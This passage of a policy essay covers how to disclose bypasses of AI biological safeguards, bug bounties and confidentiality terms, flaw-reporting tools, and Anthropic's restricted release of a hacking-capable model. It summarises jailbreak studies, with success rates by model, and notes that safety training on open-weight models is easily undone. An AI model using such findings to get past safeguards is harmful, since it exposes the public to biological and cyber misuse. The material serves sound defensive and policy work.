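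If the explanation is correct, it remains correct after the company repairs the chatbot. A deadline for publishing it would protect nobody, because no company could use the time to make the information harmless. The finder should show it only to people who need it to judge or reduce the danger, as cautious biologists do with the sequence of a new pathogen.

Whether a chatbot's answer should be kept secret, and how closely, depends on what it adds to public knowledge. The chatbot may have repeated a textbook or made something up, and a finder without training in biology may not be able to tell. Asking one trusted expert is much safer than posting the answer to see what people think.

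The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws a similar line for companies that test their models for biological risks.

| Who may see the information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted researchers, governments and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods and detailed results |
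| The developer and others who need it to act | Ways to exploit a particular model, and private test data |

Under these guidelines, companies can share the details of a bypass more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Restrictions on sharing detailed threat scenarios have no such time limit, and the Forum wants the most serious scenarios to stay mostly private.

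Twelve months is about four times Project Zero's 90 days, and the Forum's members are the companies that publication would embarrass. Whether they need that long is disputed. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Both have tested AI safeguards, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

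A fix can also be less complete than a software patch. It may block one version of a method but miss a close variation, or the same method may still work on another company's model. Fixing a hosted model helps less if attackers can switch to an open-weight model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best open-weight model it tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts. A finder should therefore check which other models are affected before treating the bypass as safe to describe.

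### The Shanghai report

In July 2026, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to search for ways around biological safeguards and ran it against 14 models from nine developers. On 100 specialised high-risk tasks, it succeeded 26% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 60% against GPT-5.5 and every time against three other models. On 200 broader requests, it succeeded every time against ten of the 14.

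The researchers allowed up to 18 attempts at each task and counted the task as a success if any attempt produced a dangerous answer. Another AI model, GPT-4o, classified which answers were dangerous. The results show that a persistent attacker with this tool could often get a model to try to help, but not how often the help would have been correct.

The team also examined some of the answers, in which models proposed altered genetic sequences based on known viruses. Computer predictions suggested that some of the changes might make a virus more infectious. In the abstract, the team goes further and claims that selected designs "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings", but it later explains that it did not make the hazardous proteins, in keeping with biosafety rules. Its claim that models can design DNA that escapes screening has a similar weakness, because the team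 checked the designs with a general program for comparing sequences and doesn't report testing them on the updated software that DNA companies adopted after the Paraphrase Project.

The researchers say they followed coordinated disclosure and contacted "relevant model developers" before publishing. They don't name those developers, and they give no dates, responses or fixes. A reader can't tell whether all nine developers heard about the problem, or whether the bypasses still worked when the report came out. Project Zero's early notices at least name the product and the deadline.

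The team redacted sensitive sequences and usable instructions from its examples, as biosecurity's rules would require. It followed computer security's rules less well, because it left out dates and developers' responses. Including them would have helped attackers very little and would have let customers and governments see which developers had acted.

The report also gives success rates for each model by name, which helps customers compare the models but shows attackers where to start. The Frontier Model Forum accepts naming models that are already public, but advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones and wants exploitable weaknesses kept private until the developer fixes them. Publishing the rates after the fixes would have met both concerns for the hosted models.

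In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin compared two AI agents built for biological research with three ordinary chatbots. They graded answers from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for something resembling a workable procedure. The agents scored 2 or 3 in all ten categories of request, while the chatbots mostly refused. The researchers published the grades but withheld the prompts, biological sequences and detailed answers.

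This protects the dangerous material, but readers have to trust the grading. The result also complicates disclosure, because one company can build an agent on another's model. If the model refuses a request on its own but helps when run inside the agent, the finder may need to contact both companies.

### Bounties and confidentiality

Some developers pay outsiders to look for ways around their models' biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* opened in July 2025 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got a model to answer all ten of the company's test questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement.

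The fixed questions help biosecurity because finders can prove that a bypass works without thinking up new dangerous questions, the kind of brainstorming that Bakerlee and Alexanian warn against. The confidentiality agreement is much broader, covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It asked participants to test a system before its public release so that the company could fix any weaknesses first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing a bypass without the company's consent, even after the problem has been fixed.

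Anthropic is more open about bypasses that help with computer attacks than about those that help with biological attacks. It launched a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for reporting such computer-attack bypasses in Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly shut down access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities days after the model's launch.

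Another possible reason is that a dangerous biological answer stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the bypass. That would justify keeping the answer secret permanently, but not the bypass's existence, its severity or how long the developer took to fix it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have supported the bounties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the bounties could reduce risks as vulnerability disclosure does for ordinary software. But software disclosure normally ends in publication, which the biological bounties make no provision for.

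### Legal risk and missing channels

A finder who isn't in a bounty programme may break a company's rules just by testing its safeguards. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that a company's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of them can deter honest research. It argues that companies should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke the company's rules for testing.

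Companies' existing promises of legal protection may not cover bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, so it is unclear whether the legal protection in those programmes applies. Anthropic's former programme for security reports had HackerOne's standard safe harbour, but Anthropic's HackerOne listing (2026) left the entry for a separate AI safe harbour blank. The blank entry gives little reassurance to someone worried about reporting a bypass, though it doesn't mean Anthropic would sue.

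*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. Of these, 96 (36%) had no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

The study classed 46 companies, typically model providers, as proactive because they specified which AI problems others could report. Another 115 had a policy that didn't address AI. The remaining 103 either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. Since 96 companies had no channel, very few can have deliberately refused AI reports.

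Policies that discussed AI accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it, 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaks. These percentages cover at most the 48 policies that mention AI, so at most about 13 of the 264 companies expressly invited reports of jailbreaks. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most of 320 real incidents involving AI companies concerned harmful content.

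The sample includes makers of data tools and coding assistants, few of which need biological safeguards, so it reflects the industry's habits more than those of the companies with the most capable models. But some of those companies also exclude bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Google directs people to feedback tools in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain how the bypass works.

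Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and argue that a finder outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a biological bypass. This may be too strong for Anthropic, whose *Voluntary Commitments* lists several ways for outsiders to report security flaws and other safety issues. But finders can't tell from a general reporting form whether the right team will read their report, or what they will be allowed to publish later.

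### Can a company bury the report?

A company that receives a confidential report may fix the problem quietly or do nothing, and outsiders can't tell which. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and had no way to find out whether xAI had acted on the report.

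Companies have reasons to play down such reports. Admitting a serious bypass is embarrassing, and a written record of the risk could help someone sue for negligence. The companies usually judge the severity themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Outsiders would struggle to correct them because there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out.

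An NDA with no end date makes this worse, because it removes the threat of publication that made software companies take reports seriously. It may also keep a finder from warning other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say current agreements don't clearly allow someone who finds a bypass affecting several models to report it to more than one company, so one company could fix its own model while its competitors' models remained vulnerable.

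These are good objections to keeping a bypass secret permanently, but not to withholding the answers it gets from the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. They want people who find a bypass to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers. Companies would then face a deadline without anyone having to publish dangerous biological information.

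If the deadline passed without a fix, the finder would normally publish the technical details under computer security's rules. With a biological bypass, readers could then use the method to collect dangerous answers until the company acted, and keep those answers afterwards. A better penalty would be to announce that the company had known about a serious bypass for 90 days without fixing it. This would tell attackers little, because it is already well known that people find bypasses in the most advanced models. A finder who had signed OpenAI's agreement would risk breaching it by making even this announcement.

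The announcement might not be enough, because an AI company could dismiss the bypass as theoretical, just as software companies once dismissed flaws. Someone independent would have to confirm the bypass without publishing it. If the company still did nothing, a government might have to step in.

### One report for many developers

Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that could take on part of this work. It would receive reports of AI flaws and pass them to everyone able to help, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would set the date for telling the public about sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. The proposal accompanied a paper by 34 experts in AI, security, law and policy.

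They also designed a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the company policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, they recommend saying how often the bad answer appears. A chatbot can respond differently to the same question, so a single screenshot doesn't show whether a bypass is reliable.

This proposal's 2026 successor is a working tool. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and the longest form had 53 fields. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models usually had to fill in a different form for each company.

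FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that apply to the case. A basic report includes the reporter's identity, the system, the type of flaw, its effects, the date and a description. The reporter can also add evidence, steps to reproduce the flaw and plans for publication.

When the reporter names the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to developers, security agencies such as CISA, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI incidents. The reporter chooses who receives it, or downloads it and sends it privately. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so there is no central collection of reports for an attacker to steal.

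This saves the finder of a shared bypass a lot of work, but the companies still have to agree on when to publish, as with DNA-order screening tools. FLARE-AI relies on coordinators such as CERT/CC to arrange that agreement. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also agreed to share information about such problems, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this arrangement.

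FLARE-AI also depends on companies agreeing to take part. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it at its launch on July 1 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI can't make a company respond to a report or fix a flaw, and it doesn't by itself release a finder from an NDA.

The safest report of a bypassed biological safeguard leaves out the model's harmful answer. The finder can include a redacted example, as Barton-Cooper did, and give the full text only to someone qualified to judge it. One of FLARE-AI's opening questions is whether a report involves child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. If it does, the tool stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The opening questions include no similar check for dangerous biology, so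 a finder trying to be thorough could send a harmful answer to a dozen organisations, although public databases are meant to receive less detail than developers.

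## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced and a model withheld

An outsider who gets past a model's safeguards has to rely on the developer to fix them, but a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model is both finder and vendor, and can keep the model off the market. Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found many of the open-source flaws on the company's dashboard. On April 7, 2026, it announced that the model could find serious software flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. It gave the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

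### What Anthropic shared, and with whom

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

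Anthropic's security researchers published an account of how Mythos Preview discovers, reproduces and patches real flaws, and a longer document called a system card set out the test methods and results. The company, which had not built a specialised hacking tool, attributed the model's ability to its general skill with code, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find the mistakes in it.

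Anthropic withheld most of the model's findings as well as the model itself. It gave totals and a few examples, and promised much more detail once users had widely installed the patches. In one example, Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates by attacking wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the forged certificates to make a fake bank website look genuine. Anthropic outlined this flaw once a patch was available and left the technical analysis for later.

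In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, Anthropic gave two reasons for its decision. No company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, and other companies would soon have models just as capable. Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone if it had strong safeguards, or kept it to itself if no rivals were close behind.

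Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

These figures came from Anthropic and its partners, but a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, also tested the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

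The simulated company was small and poorly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out long attacks by itself, but not the idea that every company was vulnerable to it.

### The partners' confidentiality terms

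Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had asked for. A company that discovers hundreds of serious flaws in its own products has obvious reasons to want confidentiality. But two banks may use the same software, and if an agreement stops one from describing a flaw it found, the other won't know to look for it.

Anthropic loosened the terms before August 2026. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, partners could share findings and good practices with security teams at other companies, regulators and the public, though they were still expected to follow the usual customs of coordinated disclosure. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the company had adapted the agreements as the programme matured.

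Politicians and regulators also asked questions. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. His objection resembles Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about the biological bug bounties. Glasswing's revised terms dealt with it better, because they let partners warn others while keeping the details of unpatched flaws private.

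### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had withheld a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing in a fairly convincing style. It published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

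By then the restriction was already failing. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published a model of about the same size, which they built from OpenAI's description.

No flood of machine-written deception followed GPT-2's release. People did later use language models for spam, phishing and fake accounts, but mostly years later and with much more capable models. OpenAI had correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but expected them much too early. Nobody can tell whether the nine-month delay prevented any misuse.

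Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, and a delay could achieve more, though the earlier case made it easy to suspect that Anthropic was exaggerating too. OpenAI was guessing how people might use persuasive text, whereas Mythos Preview had found real flaws that vendors then repaired. Defenders could use the extra time in 2026 to patch software, but in 2019 there was no comparable fix for readers' susceptibility to fake news.

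### A mixture of two cultures

Anthropic handled the individual flaws much as Project Zero would. It gave the model only to people it had vetted, as a cautious biologist might with a dangerous sample. But it also announced what the model could do, which many people in biosecurity would have considered an information hazard.

The announcement had a defensive purpose. The Mythos results gave companies a reason to spend money on faster patching, which they would otherwise be unlikely to do. Anthropic also needed dozens of organisations to take part, so the model's existence would probably not have stayed secret for long.

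The arrangement had no end date. A software vendor knows when Project Zero will publish, but Anthropic tied the wider release of its model to safeguards whose strength it would judge itself. On May 22 it wrote that no company had good enough safeguards. On June 9, 18 days later, it released a safeguarded version to the public, along with an upgraded model, Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners and selected biology researchers. According to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026), the safeguards sometimes sent harmless questions to a weaker model, which the company accepted so that it could release the safeguarded version widely. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but customers had to rely on Anthropic's own judgment of them.

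### Who benefited, and who was left out

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in its first month, and everyone else had to defend their systems without it. Anthropic answered that its partners make software used by billions of people, who would all benefit from the repairs. But only people who install the repairs benefit from them. Luta Security cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches in 2025, up from about 5% in 2023. In most of those cases a patch already existed.

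Anthropic also pointed outsiders to its public models. In the three weeks after it launched a code-checking tool called Claude Security, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That helps answer people who felt abandoned, but it weakens the claim that defenders needed special access. If ordinary models could find so many flaws, much of the benefit of Glasswing may have come from getting large companies to look for them.

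Another objection is that the announcement told rivals what they could achieve. The timing weakens this objection, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month, too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that Mythos Preview's abilities came from the same general improvements that every other leading laboratory was pursuing. Rivals were therefore likely to discover the ability in their own models whether or not Anthropic mentioned it.

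The reply is less convincing for companies further behind. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) deliberately trained its next model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai may have planned this anyway, but Anthropic had shown that the ability was achievable and that large companies would want it.

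Anthropic also gained commercially. The credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to an expensive product, and calling the model too dangerous to sell helped advertise it. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were soon offering their own counterparts to organisations that felt left out, such as European banks. In June, the research group Epoch AI described sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe.

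A commercial motive doesn't show that the danger was invented, and the British tests are better evidence of whether it was than anyone's view of Anthropic's sincerity. Keeping the model from most customers for two months also cost the company sales. The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 counts against the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and close accounts, so its launch couldn't show what would happen once anyone could run a similar model privately.

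### How long the head start lasted

The length of the head start depends on which rival ends it.

| When in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers | Finished it in 2 of 10 attempts |
| June | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Anyone who downloaded it | About as capable as Claude models from November 2025 to February 2026 |
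| About the end of August | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Anyone who downloaded it | Close to Mythos Preview at building attacks |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's customers | Took over a much harder network in all 12 attempts, with safeguards off |

Mythos Preview's lead over another company's best model lasted a few weeks at most. The news site gentic.news reported the GPT-5.5 result, which is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos Preview's because each model had only ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones six times out of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By late June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

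For defenders, the more important date is when attackers could use such a model unmonitored. Some people thought this had happened in June. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had matched Mythos at finding flaws, though it did so only in targeted tests. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

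GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and published the parameters about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

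Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had reason to stress the danger of a free alternative. In October, the security company Irregular reported more modest abilities. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). So GLM-5.3 was near Mythos Preview at writing an attack on a particular flaw, but perhaps further behind at carrying out a whole break-in.

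Five months was slightly less than Anthropic had expected. Luta Security reports that in May, Anthropic predicted public models of this class within six to 18 months. Five months was long enough for partners to find thousands of flaws, but much too short to fix most of those in open-source software. Maintainers there had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported by early November, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

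Meanwhile, the most capable models had moved well beyond Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, which took the institute five months to build and had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

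The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and again no defenders were watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, within eight months the leading models had gone from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. OpenAI, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability as "Critical", sold the model with safeguards instead of withholding it.

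### Why nobody can repair an open-weight model

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every request. OpenAI, for instance, can make its models refuse more requests from accounts that look risky. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can keep trying, but OpenAI may notice the attempts.

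GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, a set of files containing 320 billion numbers. Anyone can copy the files to a private computer and run the model there, without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Training the model to refuse harmful requests changes the numbers themselves, but the AI Security Institute notes that people who have the files can often undo this training easily. Z.ai's licence also allows them to modify the model and pass it on.

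Z.ai could publish a safer version, but it can't replace the copies already downloaded. People install software patches because the flaws put them in danger, whereas someone who plans to attack others with GLM-5.3 has every reason to keep the version that helps them do it. Like a genetic sequence, the model can be restricted only before it is published.

As precautions, Z.ai spent about two weeks testing the model with vetted security partners before publishing the parameters, and it reserved the model's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The delay gave the partners a short head start of their own. Verifying users restricts access much less once the parameters are public, because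 people can run the model without asking Z.ai.

By October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered this a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence that the worst fears were premature, as with GPT-2, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves the developer no records, and investigators may never learn which model was used.

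Open release also addresses the complaint that Glasswing left most defenders out. A hospital or small software company that Anthropic didn't invite can download GLM-5.3 and search its own systems without sending its code to anyone. It still has to repair whatever it finds, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has missed. Nobody can recall the model, but vendors can defend people against it by repairing the software it would attack.

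How long they have depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. In July the AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 fit that estimate. If the same gap holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, anyone will be able to download a comparable model between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that the gap may change, and an open-weight developer might also decide not to publish a model that capable.

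## What decides whether disclosure helps

People who had found a kernel flaw, a more contagious influenza virus or an AI model that could hack had to ask similar questions before telling anyone. They had to consider whether anybody could remove the danger and how soon, whether somebody else would find it in the meantime, and how much the details would help an attacker. In some cases they also had to ask whether well-meaning people would create the danger if nobody warned them.

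| Case | Who could fix it, and how soon | Could others find it? | Would the details help an attacker? | Would well-meaning people create it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Project Zero flaw | The vendor, usually within 90 days | Unlikely within 90 days before AI tools, much likelier in 2026 | Yes, though often with only one step | No |
| Dirty Frag | Kernel developers, within days | Yes, one of its flaws within nine hours | Yes, they made a working attack | No |
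| Bird flu papers | Nobody could quickly protect everyone | Yes, two groups had similar results | Experts disagreed | Two laboratories already had |
| Botulinum toxin "type H" | An existing antitoxin already worked | Unlikely without a sample | Somewhat, but toxins are hard to spread | No, it occurred naturally |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody | Yes, chemists described the idea in 1992 | Very little for at least ten years | Yes |
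| AI-redesigned toxins | Makers of screening software, at first within two weeks | Easily, but few people were looking | Perhaps, though nobody had made the toxins | No |
| Bypass of a hosted AI model | The developer, if it acts | Probably | Yes, until the fix | No |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Software vendors, flaw by flaw | Yes, a rival within weeks | The announcement a little, the model a lot | Yes, rivals were building similar models |

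Software vulnerabilities can usually be repaired, unlike most biological ones, but that difference alone doesn't determine whether to disclose a danger. Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria made sense, even though nobody could have protected the world's plants and animals from them, because scientists were working towards making the bacteria and an attacker couldn't yet use the warning.

The Australian government used a similar argument about a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, it thought publication was safer largely because another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Other Australian scientists replied that anyone could have predicted the result. If they were right, attackers learned less from publication than it seemed, but careful scientists also got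 less of a warning.

Finders often have to guess at these answers. The discoverers of the botulinum toxin wrongly thought no antitoxin worked. The chance of rediscovery is also hard to judge from the difficulty of the work alone, because it depends on how many people are looking, as DNA-order screening showed.

Far more people are now looking for flaws in software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of what AI has changed in vulnerability research, counted 10,326 people and teams credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits.

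### The offence-defence balance of knowledge

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire asked why computer scientists say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Secrecy works best against a first attack. Hackers can easily test a firewall or a popular program repeatedly and soon learn what its makers tried to hide, whereas an army that walks into a hidden minefield has had no chance to practise.

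Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked the same question about AI research. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". One of the two people at Brown University who rebuilt the model objected that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether such arguments still worked outside software.

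How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, and on whether they can use it. A paper may contain everything needed for an attack, or only one part of a project that also takes money and experience. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. For example, someone with a program that detects AI-written text can practise writing text that it misses.

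Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. The ones who benefit most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", meaning they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts, while computer code also helps people who couldn't have written it. A trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

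According to the paper, how much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the danger, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good defence exists, and what it would cost to spread that defence. A company can change its website for every visitor at once, but somebody has to replace door locks one by one. Some knowledge has almost no defensive use. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

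Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing anyway. If every team reasoned like that, all of them would publish. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which also partly addresses the unilateralist's curse.

They mainly warn against applying software's norms to AI research by default. A software patch is often quick to write and easy to distribute, and attackers may well find the flaw without help. They argue that AI more often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers as fake.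 They tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases".

The paper covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Even if publication would harm security, those benefits could still outweigh the harm.

### How the 2020 argument has held up

Later events support much of the warning. A correct answer to a dangerous biology question contains no error to fix, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Shevlane and Dafoe also advised judging a line of research by what it was likely to lead to, not by the faults of its latest model. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was of little use for propaganda because its writing was too hard to control. Researchers were already solving that problem when Shevlane and Dafoe's paper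 appeared, and most of the misuse came with later models.

AI has changed which attackers benefit from published details. A beginner can ask a model to explain a technical paper, so the details are useful to more people. More attackers can also find software flaws without any paper, so withholding the details protects less than it did. In biology, the first change may matter more, because AI can explain a method to people who still couldn't have discovered it.

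The argument about social habits fits the events of 2026 less well. The best-documented dangerous ability of that year's models was breaking into computers, and vendors can repair software. For this ability, the norms of computer security suit AI better than the 2020 paper suggests.

Mosk (2026) provides some evidence in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing large companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the Chinese companies, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.4%.

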